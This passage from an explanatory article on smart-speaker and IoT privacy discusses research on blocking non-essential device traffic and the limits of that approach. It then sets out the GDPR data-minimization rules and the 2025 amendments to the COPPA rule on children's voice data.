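*Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (Palmese, Mandalari and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap. Two Echo Dots needed only two destinations each, while the researchers could block 48 for one and 46 for the other. More than 90% of each speaker's traffic went to destinations it didn't need.

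A household can probably block less than these figures suggest. Both teams tested only a few functions, and they used the amount of data a speaker uploaded, not whether its answer was right, to judge whether it had worked. A connection that a speaker doesn't need to answer a trivia question may still be important. For instance, one blockable destination for a Samsung smart-home hub seems from its name to supply software updates, which can fix security flaws.

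A household also can't use the same blocklist for every device. Mandalari and colleagues calculated that a single shared list would have broken three of their devices. For example, one Amazon address was unnecessary for another company's Alexa speaker but essential for the Echo Dot. Palmese and colleagues trained software to recognize unneeded traffic. It was almost perfect on the devices it was trained on, but no better than guessing on some other types of device.

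Even if a router blocked every connection that devices didn't need, most of the household's data flows would stay the same. An Echo has to reach Amazon to answer a request, and the router can't control what Amazon then keeps or shares.

### What the law requires of companies

Data minimization, a principle of EU law, makes companies responsible for limiting the data they collect, rather than relying on households to change their privacy settings. Under the GDPR, a company may process only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its stated purposes. It generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible purpose or keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. By default, its products must also process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, so the company can't justify excessive default collection by letting users turn it off.

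This principle resembles the household's test, but under the law, need depends on the purpose the company has specified rather than on the request someone made. A year of lamp history isn't necessary for turning off a lamp, but it may be necessary for a feature that predicts when people will forget to turn it off. The dispute is then over whether the company has a legal basis, such as consent, for running that feature.

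Mandalari and colleagues cite data minimization as a reason to block unneeded traffic. But a connection that someone can safely block may serve another lawful purpose, so it isn't proof of a violation. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it generally won't stop one flatmate from reading another's requests.

US federal law has a narrower rule for children under 13. The FTC amended its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule bans companies from keeping a child's data indefinitely and requires them to publish a written retention policy. A company also needs a parent's separate consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The rule now explicitly treats voiceprints as personal information.

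Under one exception, a company can record a child's voice without first asking a parent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately afterward.

The rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. A seven-year-old who asks ordinary Alexa for a story may therefore have less protection than one who uses Amazon Kids, unless Amazon knows the speaker is a child. To recognize the child by voice, Amazon would need a voice model, which is more data about the child.
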